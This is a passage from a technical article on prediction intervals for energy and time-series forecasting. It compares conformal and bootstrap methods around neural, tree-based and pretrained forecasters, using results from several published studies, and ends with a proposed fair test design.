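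Running adaptive conformal inference with 30 step sizes adds almost no computation. All 30 versions share the same forecaster and calibration set, so each extra version requires computing only one more quantile per forecast.

Retraining the two-hour network daily takes 730 hours a year, which one machine can easily handle. One machine cannot retrain it hourly, because each run takes longer than the time between forecasts. Daily retraining of a 30-member ensemble would need three machines, and a forward bootstrap with 1,000 refits would need 84. A practical compromise is to retrain monthly and update only the errors in between.

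Some methods leave the forecaster unchanged but train a model of its errors. SPCI refits a random forest at every step, whereas HopCPT trains its similarity network once.

### Calibrating a pretrained forecaster

*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) defines a time series foundation model as one trained on data from several domains that can forecast unseen series without retraining on them. The survey treats calibrating the model's output as one of several ways to adapt it after pretraining.

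In conformal prediction, pretraining largely removes the competition for data between training and calibration. A pretrained model needs a stretch of recent history as input, called its context, but no local training set. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour et al., July 2025) tested this on hourly demand from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The pretrained models used 512 of the year's 8,760 readings as context, which left 8,248, or 94%, for calibration.

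The next table compares three pretrained models with LightGBM, the decision-tree method, for 24-hour forecasts and nominal 90% intervals. Widths are presumably in megawatts.

| Model | One year of data: calibration errors | Coverage | Width | 93 days of data: calibration errors | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 80% for training | 1,714 | 89.0% | 5,621 | 408 | 89.0% | 5,655 |
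| LightGBM, 20% for training | 6,854 | 96.7% | 10,748 | 1,632 | 89.2% | 9,328 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 8,248 | 86.3% | 4,113 | 1,720 | 91.3% | 3,953 |
| TimesFM | 8,248 | 89.8% | 4,411 | 1,720 | 90.0% | 4,258 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 8,248 | 85.8% | 4,296 | 1,720 | 89.4% | 4,108 |

With 93 days of data, Chronos-Bolt's intervals were 30% narrower than those of the better LightGBM version because its mean forecast error was about 45% lower. Extra calibration data make the width more precise but do not reduce it.

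A full year of calibration errors did not improve coverage either. For Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0, coverage was lower than with 93 days. Achour and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to a lack of exchangeability, and older errors from other seasons may have been a poor guide. But the test covered only 20 days at this horizon. The standard error of each coverage figure is between 1.4 and 6.7 percentage points, depending on how strongly misses cluster within a day, so a shortfall of four points could be due to chance. With the year of data, these two models also had coverage below 87% at horizons of three and seven days.

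The benefit of needing no training data is clearer for short series. Another experiment used 1,428 monthly series of 66 observations each, with each series calibrated separately. The results below are for forecasts up to nine months ahead, and the mean error is relative to a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Model | Calibration errors per series | Coverage | Width | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
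| LightGBM, 80% for training | about 8 | 83.3% | 1,322 | 0.83 |
| LightGBM, 50% for training | 21 | 86.1% | 1,378 | 0.86 |
| LightGBM, 20% for training | about 34 | 89.9% | 1,523 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM | 25 | 87.8% | 1,302 | 0.71 |

LightGBM could not both forecast accurately and leave enough errors for calibration. With eight calibration errors, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage, even for exchangeable data. TimesFM kept 25 errors for calibration and still had the most accurate forecasts and the narrowest intervals, although its coverage was slightly below the target.

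All these intervals have a constant width across the forecast horizon and use only point forecasts, even from models such as Chronos that output a whole distribution. Calibrating each horizon separately, or correcting the model's own quantiles, would probably distribute the width better.

Pretraining can also make calibration fail. If the pretraining data included the operator's own published demand figures, the model's errors on them would be too small, and the band would be too narrow for future demand. Achour and colleagues chose models that had not been pretrained on the test datasets. An operator should calibrate on data recorded after the model's release where possible.

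Bootstrap methods that retrain the network gain much less from pretrained models. TimesFM has 200 million parameters and was trained on roughly 100 billion data points, so training it a thousand times is infeasible. Storing 1,000 versions of the 500-million-parameter TimesFM 2.0 would take about 2 terabytes. Resampling the local series does not change the pretrained weights. The operator could fine-tune the model on each resample, or feed it artificial histories as context, which requires one forecast per history, but the forecasts would then vary only with the local data. Errors from pretraining would be the same in every version. The simple bootstrap that adds randomly drawn calibration errors to the forecast does include pretraining errors and needs no retraining.

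## What direct comparisons have measured

### Tests with neural networks

*Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing the two approaches for neural networks, although it did not test forecasting. It tried 20 bootstrap and conformal algorithms on 11 regression datasets, one of which consisted of images. Cross-conformal prediction gave the best trade-off, with competitive coverage and width for less computation. With ten folds it trains ten networks, whereas one of the bootstrap methods needs more than 1,000 for accurate tail percentiles.

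Their bootstrap methods differ from Wu's. Each network trains on resampled observations, and the interval combines the networks' forecasts with their out-of-bag errors. One version adds the variance of the forecasts to the variance of the errors and assumes normality. The other adds a randomly drawn out-of-bag error to each network's forecast and takes quantiles of the sums. Out-of-bag errors already include estimation error, so both versions count it twice. In the previous section's example, this made the band about 10% too wide. A bootstrap without this flaw might have come closer to cross-conformal prediction. The datasets also provide little evidence about autocorrelation or structural breaks.

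Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, tested networks on a task much like the running example. The networks forecast German electricity prices for all 24 hours of the next day, and output a mean and a variance for each hour. The training data ended in November 2022. The following year served for tuning and calibration, and the year to November 2024 for testing. The study compared four additions to this basic network:

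- An ensemble averages the distributions from five or ten networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons during forecasting as well as training, so 30 passes through one network give 30 distributions to average.
- An evidential network outputs a distribution over the mean and variance themselves.
- Conformal prediction ignores the network's variance and sets a width for each hour from past absolute errors.

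Lebedev and colleagues cite the earlier finding that random initialization and shuffling suffice for ensembles, and describe no resampling. The study therefore compares conformal prediction with deep ensembles and dropout, but not with the bootstrap.

The table shows results for nominal 90% intervals, with widths in euros per megawatt-hour. The score is the average pinball loss over the 1% to 99% quantiles, and lower is better. LEAR is a linear regression on past prices and other inputs, and its own intervals come from a GARCH model.

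| Forecaster | Own intervals: coverage | Width | Score | Conformal: coverage | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.5% | 58.8 | 6.39 | 87.9% | 66.7 | 6.33 |
| Ensemble of ten | 85.8% | 62.9 | 6.09 | 87.7% | 64.0 | 6.11 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 87.4% | 61.4 | 5.90 | 88.2% | 62.9 | 5.94 |
| Evidential network | 13.4% | 6.4 | 7.51 | 87.7% | 61.6 | 5.91 |
| LEAR | 91.7% | 57.1 | 4.66 | 91.4% | 52.8 | 4.67 |

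Conformal calibration raised the single network's coverage by 6 points, but the ensemble's by only 2 and dropout's by 1, because those two already had wider intervals. It made the evidential network's useless intervals usable, but barely changed the other networks' scores. One likely reason is that a conformal width based on absolute errors doesn't adjust to the network's own estimate of which days are harder to forecast.

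The conformal intervals around the networks' forecasts still covered about 2 percentage points too few outcomes. The initial calibration errors came from the same year used to choose the networks' tuning parameters, so they were probably too small, although a rolling window gradually replaced them. Lebedev and colleagues also refitted LEAR for every forecast but kept the networks fixed throughout the test year. LEAR's advantage may therefore come as much from refitting as from using a linear model.

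### EnbPI against other conformal methods

Three other comparisons include EnbPI, which uses a bootstrap ensemble but sets the width of its band from past errors. These comparisons can show whether a bootstrap ensemble improves a conformal band, but not whether simulated errors work better than past ones.

Stocker and colleagues simulated four kinds of series, 50 times each, with 300 observations each for training, calibration and testing. The forecaster was a linear autoregression with fixed coefficients. On the three stationary series, split conformal prediction, recency weights, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) and EnbPI all covered close to the 90% target. Only a version of split conformal prediction that works with blocks of two or three observations covered too little. EnbPI had the widest intervals and took the most computing time. Recency weights took about as much computing time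 as ordinary split conformal prediction, and ACI took somewhat more.

The extra width of EnbPI's intervals probably did not come from bootstrap variance, although Stocker and colleagues suggest it did. Averaging 25 linear models fitted to resamples of 300 observations gives almost the same forecasts as a single model. Neural networks gain more from averaging, so there is little reason to expect the same result with them.

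In the fourth series, the mean rose by one standard deviation of the noise just as the test began. Coverage fell to about 84% for split conformal but stayed near 90% for ACI and EnbPI. EnbPI had an advantage over split conformal because it replaced old errors with new ones, while split conformal kept its original calibration set. Coverage also stayed near 90% with exponential and linear recency weights, which is puzzling because, according to the description, these methods only reweighted errors from before the shift, and those errors contain no information about it.

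EnbPI did worse in Sabashvili's benchmark of 12-month sales forecasts, which also used a linear forecaster. EnbPI and SPCI both fell short of 90% coverage, SPCI by more. Split conformal prediction at each horizon, ACI and ARIMA's own normal-theory intervals all reached the target. On a larger set of series, the split method had the best Winkler scores, followed by ARIMA's intervals and then ACI.

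This is weak evidence against bootstrap ensembles. The ARIMA forecasts for EnbPI and SPCI came from one software library and those for split conformal prediction and ACI from another, so the forecasts may have differed. ARIMA also depends on the order of the observations, which independent resampling destroys. If EnbPI's residuals were one-month-ahead errors, they would also be too small for forecasts a year ahead.

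A third method, the conformal routine in the statsforecast library, also fell short. Sabashvili kept the default settings, which use only two calibration errors, so the result probably reflects those settings rather than the method.

In *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained three neural architectures (DLinear, PatchTST and TimesNet) to forecast one step ahead on French electricity prices, electricity load, temperature and wind power. The series had 13,871 to 52,704 observations, and the last tenth of each served as the test period. Li and Zhu built 95% intervals around each model's forecasts with split conformal prediction, recency weights, ACI, AgACI, conformalized quantile regression and EnbPI with 30 bootstrap networks.

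EnbPI did well in several of these tests. For electricity prices with PatchTST, EnbPI and split conformal prediction were the first methods to show adequate coverage, and EnbPI's intervals were narrower. For wind power with DLinear and PatchTST, split conformal prediction was the first to show adequate coverage but had the widest intervals of all six methods. EnbPI showed adequate coverage later, with narrower intervals. Conformalized quantile regression often had adequate coverage but its intervals were too wide, and for load with PatchTST its coverage was clearly below 95%.

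The result is encouraging for bootstrap ensembles but does not isolate their effect. EnbPI averaged 30 networks and updated its errors after every observation, while split conformal prediction used one network and a fixed set of errors. EnbPI also had three handicaps:

- It received only as much history as the other methods used for training alone, although it needs no separate calibration set.
- Each of its networks stopped training according to the error on its own training data, not on validation data, which makes overfitting more likely.
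- Li and Zhu used the original version of EnbPI, whose intervals are off-centre.

To see the size of the last effect, suppose 30 networks' demand forecasts have a standard deviation of 150 MW and each out-of-bag average uses 11 of them. The averages then have a standard deviation of about 36 MW. The original version centres the interval on their 95% quantile, which is about 60 MW above the mean.

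### When a bootstrap band and a conformal band coincide

In March 2026 Statnett, Norway's grid operator, compared ten methods for building 80% intervals around forecasts of power flow on the undersea cables to Denmark. The flow results from a balancing market that clears shortly after Statnett has to check the grid for overloads. The residual-based methods used point forecasts from LightGBM, a decision-tree method. The test covered about 5,600 quarter-hours over 58 days. Widths in the table are in megawatts.

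| Method | Coverage | Width | Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, training residuals | 74% | 146 | 307 |
| Bootstrap, held-out residuals | 80% | 175 | 301 |
| Bootstrap, residuals grouped by forecast | 78% | 153 | 301 |
| Bootstrap, last 20 residuals | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Split conformal | 80% | 175 | 300 |
| Split conformal, scaled score | 78% | 155 | 269 |
| Quantile trees | 80% | 151 | 218 |
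| Quantile trees, conformalized | 81% | 155 | 218 |
| Bayesian network, normal errors | 80% | 220 | 318 |
| Bayesian network, skewed errors | 76% | 180 | 308 |

The bootstrap with held-out residuals and split conformal prediction gave nearly the same band. The bootstrap uses signed errors and split conformal uses absolute ones, but this makes little difference when there are many errors and their distribution is roughly symmetric. Switching the bootstrap from training residuals to held-out ones raised its coverage by 6 points, so the source of the residuals mattered much more than the choice between the two methods.

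Because these bootstraps never retrain the model, the experiment tests the simple bootstrap, not Wu's refitting version. Its only neural networks are Bayesian ones, which average over many plausible sets of weights.

The intervals bootstrapped from the last 20 residuals had low coverage for two reasons. Even with independent errors, the range between the 10% and 90% quantiles of 20 past errors contains only about 72% of new ones, not 80%. The rest of the shortfall, from 72% to 56%, probably arose because market conditions changed too quickly for the five-hour window of residuals to reflect them. For example, on one day the flow matched the forecast exactly from about 6:30 a.m., but the interval did not narrow until about 11:30 a.m.

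Most of the improvement in the Winkler score came from letting the width depend on the inputs. The capacity left on the cables sets hard limits on the flow, and Statnett knows these limits beforehand. Forecasts are nearly exact when the permitted range is narrow and poor when it is wide. An interval made of the limits themselves covers 100% of outcomes, so its score equals its width, 304. The constant-width bands scored about the same, from 300 to 307. Quantile trees scored 218, and clipping their intervals to the limits improved the score to 214.

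Conformal calibration added nothing to the quantile trees, whose coverage was already 80%. Statnett notes that it could still protect against poor coverage later.

### Pretrained forecasters before any correction

A conformal correction is also less useful if the forecaster's quantiles are already calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the calibration of five pretrained models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. The test data were online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. For comparison, they trained ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural forecaster, on each dataset.

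The calibration error is the absolute difference between the share of outcomes below a quantile and its nominal level, averaged over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. For the pretrained models it was generally close to or below 5 points, and they were consistently better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals were too wide. All the models were poorly calibrated on the patent data, where their intervals were too narrow.

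An error of 5 points matters for an interval. If 15% of outcomes lie below the 10% quantile and 15% above the 90% quantile, the 80% interval contains only 70% of outcomes. The test did not include the 5% and 95% quantiles that form a 90% interval, so it does not show whether the operator could use the models' 90% intervals without correction.

Adler and colleagues fitted several output layers to each pretrained network. Layers that predicted quantiles, Student's t distributions or mixtures of distributions were about equally well calibrated, but those that predicted normal distributions gave intervals that were too wide. This may be because a few extreme outcomes inflate the fitted standard deviation, which widens the middle of the distribution as well as its tails.

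Calibration was worst when models made long forecasts in stages, feeding earlier forecasts back in as inputs, and the resulting intervals were consistently too narrow. Moirai 2.0 continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile. When it produced only 16 or 32 steps at a time, the share of outcomes inside its intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. Feeding back random draws from the predicted distribution, much as the simple bootstrap does, worked better but takes more computing time because the model has to produce many paths. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast far ahead without this feedback, also tended to be better calibrated.

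Achour and colleagues, by contrast, calibrated only the point forecasts of pretrained models. Neither study tests whether conformal calibration improves the models' own quantiles.

### Why comparisons can mislead

None of the six comparisons of interval methods puts both a conformal band and a bootstrap with simulated histories around a neural time-series forecaster.

| Study | Neural forecaster | Time series | Use of the bootstrap |
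|---|---|---|---|
| Contarino and colleagues | Yes | No | Retraining on resampled observations |
| Lebedev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Stocker and colleagues | No | Simulated | Within EnbPI |
| Sabashvili | No | Yes | Within EnbPI |
| Li and Zhu | Yes | Yes | Within EnbPI |
| Statnett | Bayesian networks only | Yes | Residuals only, no retraining |

Even a study with all these features could mislead if the bands surround different forecasts. If one forecaster's errors are 20% smaller than another's at every time step, its conformal band is 20% narrower, even though the interval method is the same. In the German price data, the conformal band around LEAR was 21% narrower than the one around the single network. Statnett's Bayesian networks had a mean absolute error of 66 to 67 MW, compared with about 49 MW for the trees, so their poor scores do not show that Bayesian intervals are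 poor.

The methods must also set their band widths from comparable errors. Wu's bootstrap draws its noise from training residuals. If a conformal band calibrated on held-out errors beat it, the reason might be the difference in residuals rather than the conformal method's lack of simulation. Similarly, if one method updates its errors every day with a rolling window and the other never does, a test that includes a structural break mainly measures the value of updating.

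A band can cover too often before a break and too rarely after it, or the reverse, and still have the right average coverage. Average coverage also hid the fixed band's poor evening coverage in the first section. In Statnett's test, split conformal prediction and quantile trees both covered 80% of observations, but split conformal prediction had a Winkler score of 300 and quantile trees had 218, where lower is better.

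Dependence between forecasts also limits the evidence in these tests, as it did for the New England band. With coverage near 90%, the standard error for Lebedev and colleagues' test year is 0.3 points if all hours are independent, but 1.6 points if the band always covers either every hour of a day or none. For Statnett's 58 days, the corresponding range is 0.5 to 5 points. Dependence between days would increase the standard error further. Comparing methods on the same days removes some of this noise, but a 2-point difference in coverage could still be due to chance.

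Lebedev and colleagues also report standard deviations over ten training runs, which are at most 0.6 points for the coverage of the conformal 90% intervals. Every run used the same test year, so these figures measure the effect of randomness in training but not how coverage would differ in another year.

Having many series or many overlapping forecasts does not necessarily solve the problem. Adler and colleagues' crime data provide 4,110 forecasts from only five series. Sabashvili's thousands of sales series may all respond to the same recession or holiday season.

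The choice of score can also change the ranking. On the glucose data, Adler and colleagues found that a score based on pinball loss ranked ARIMA as the best calibrated model because its point forecasts were accurate, even though its calibration error was larger than other models'. Such a score is suitable for choosing which forecast to use, but not for checking whether a forecast's stated probabilities are right.

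### A fair test

A fair test for the demand forecast would use the same network architecture, training procedure and history for every method, but the history could be divided differently for each. The conformal method would have to set some data aside for calibration, while the bootstrap could train on all of it. The test should include this difference, so the calibration data should not be withheld from the bootstrap to make the training sets equal. Tuning should use earlier data and end before calibration begins.

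It would then compare pairs of bands that differ in one respect.

| Bands to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Simple bootstrap with training residuals and with held-out residuals | Cost of overfitted residuals |
| Simple bootstrap and split conformal, same held-out errors | Almost nothing; a check on the code |
| Split conformal around one network and around an average of 30 | Benefit of averaging |
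| Forward bootstrap with and without refitting | Benefit of simulating estimation error |
| Forward bootstrap with refitting and split conformal with a scaled score | The two complete approaches |

If the errors used for one band in a pair are updated daily, those used for the other should be too. The last pair should also have equal computing budgets. A bootstrap with 60 refits needs 61 training runs, and a conformal forecaster could use the same 61 runs to find a better architecture or average an ensemble. Comparing the bootstrap with a single conformalized network would leave out that option.

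The test needs both simulated and real series. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true rule and can calculate each interval's exact coverage, instead of only recording whether the interval contained the next value. In Wu's first series, the next value is normal with mean m = log(Y² + 1) and standard deviation 1, so an interval from L to U has coverage Φ(U − m) − Φ(L − m), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. These calculations show after which histories the intervals are too narrow. But simulations leave out the unexpected changes that real series contain.

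On real demand data, the experimenter would replay several years with a rolling origin. The results should include coverage overall, for each horizon, for groups chosen in advance such as evenings and heat waves, and for the weeks after known breaks. If the operator needs the band to cover the whole day's path, the experimenter should count the days on which all 24 hourly values stay inside it.

Comparing two methods' Winkler scores month by month gives a realistic measure of the uncertainty in their average difference. Suppose one method's score is better by 30 points on average, and the monthly difference has a standard deviation of 100 points. If the months are roughly independent, the standard error of the average difference is 29 points after one year and 13 after five. The 30-point advantage would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance after one year, but not after five.

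Li and Zhu argue that methods should be compared on width only if their coverage is adequate. A score that combines coverage and width can favour a narrow band that covers too little. Discarding only the methods whose coverage is demonstrably too low, then choosing the narrowest of the rest, is also unsafe, because a method with poor coverage may remain if there is too little data to detect the problem.

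The procedure keeps a confidence interval for each method's average miss probability. A method passes once the whole interval lies below the permitted miss rate and fails once the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise it remains undecided. The candidates for the best method are those that have not failed and whose bands are no wider than those of the narrowest method that has passed. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, this set contains the narrowest adequate method at every point in time, so the experimenter can check the results as often as desired. The guarantee does not require the series to be stationary or mixing, but it applies only to the forecasts made so far, so coverage may differ next year.

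For 24-hour forecasts issued every hour, Li and Zhu's method divides the forecasts into 24 groups, one for each starting hour, so that each outcome is known by the time of its group's next forecast. This widens the confidence interval, because the procedure has to allow for error in each group separately.

The procedure needs a lot of data. In Li and Zhu's stationary simulation with six methods, the confidence intervals were still plus or minus 2.3 percentage points after 1,500 forecasts. A method whose true miss rate was exactly the permitted 5% passed in only one of 1,000 simulations of 3,000 forecasts each. This is unavoidable, because the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true miss rate and the limit.

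The experimenter should set a tolerance for the miss rate before testing. If a method misses 10% of independent outcomes and the limit is 12%, a single test at the 5% level needs about 1,900 forecasts, or more than five years of daily ones, to have a 90% chance of showing that the method meets the limit. With a limit of 11%, it needs about four times as many.

Prediction bands should ultimately be judged by the decisions they support. Lebedev and colleagues used the price intervals to trade electricity with a simulated battery and found that better interval forecasts did not necessarily increase profit. The strategy traded only when the intervals indicated a gain, so wide intervals led to fewer trades, and trading on the neural forecasts was most profitable with intervals of about 50%.

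The pinball loss of the 90% quantile is the relevant score for an operator who buys reserve at the costs in the first section's example. This loss, multiplied by the cost of shortfall, equals the operator's total cost of reserve and shortfall minus an amount that depends only on actual demand. The method with the lowest average loss is therefore also the cheapest.
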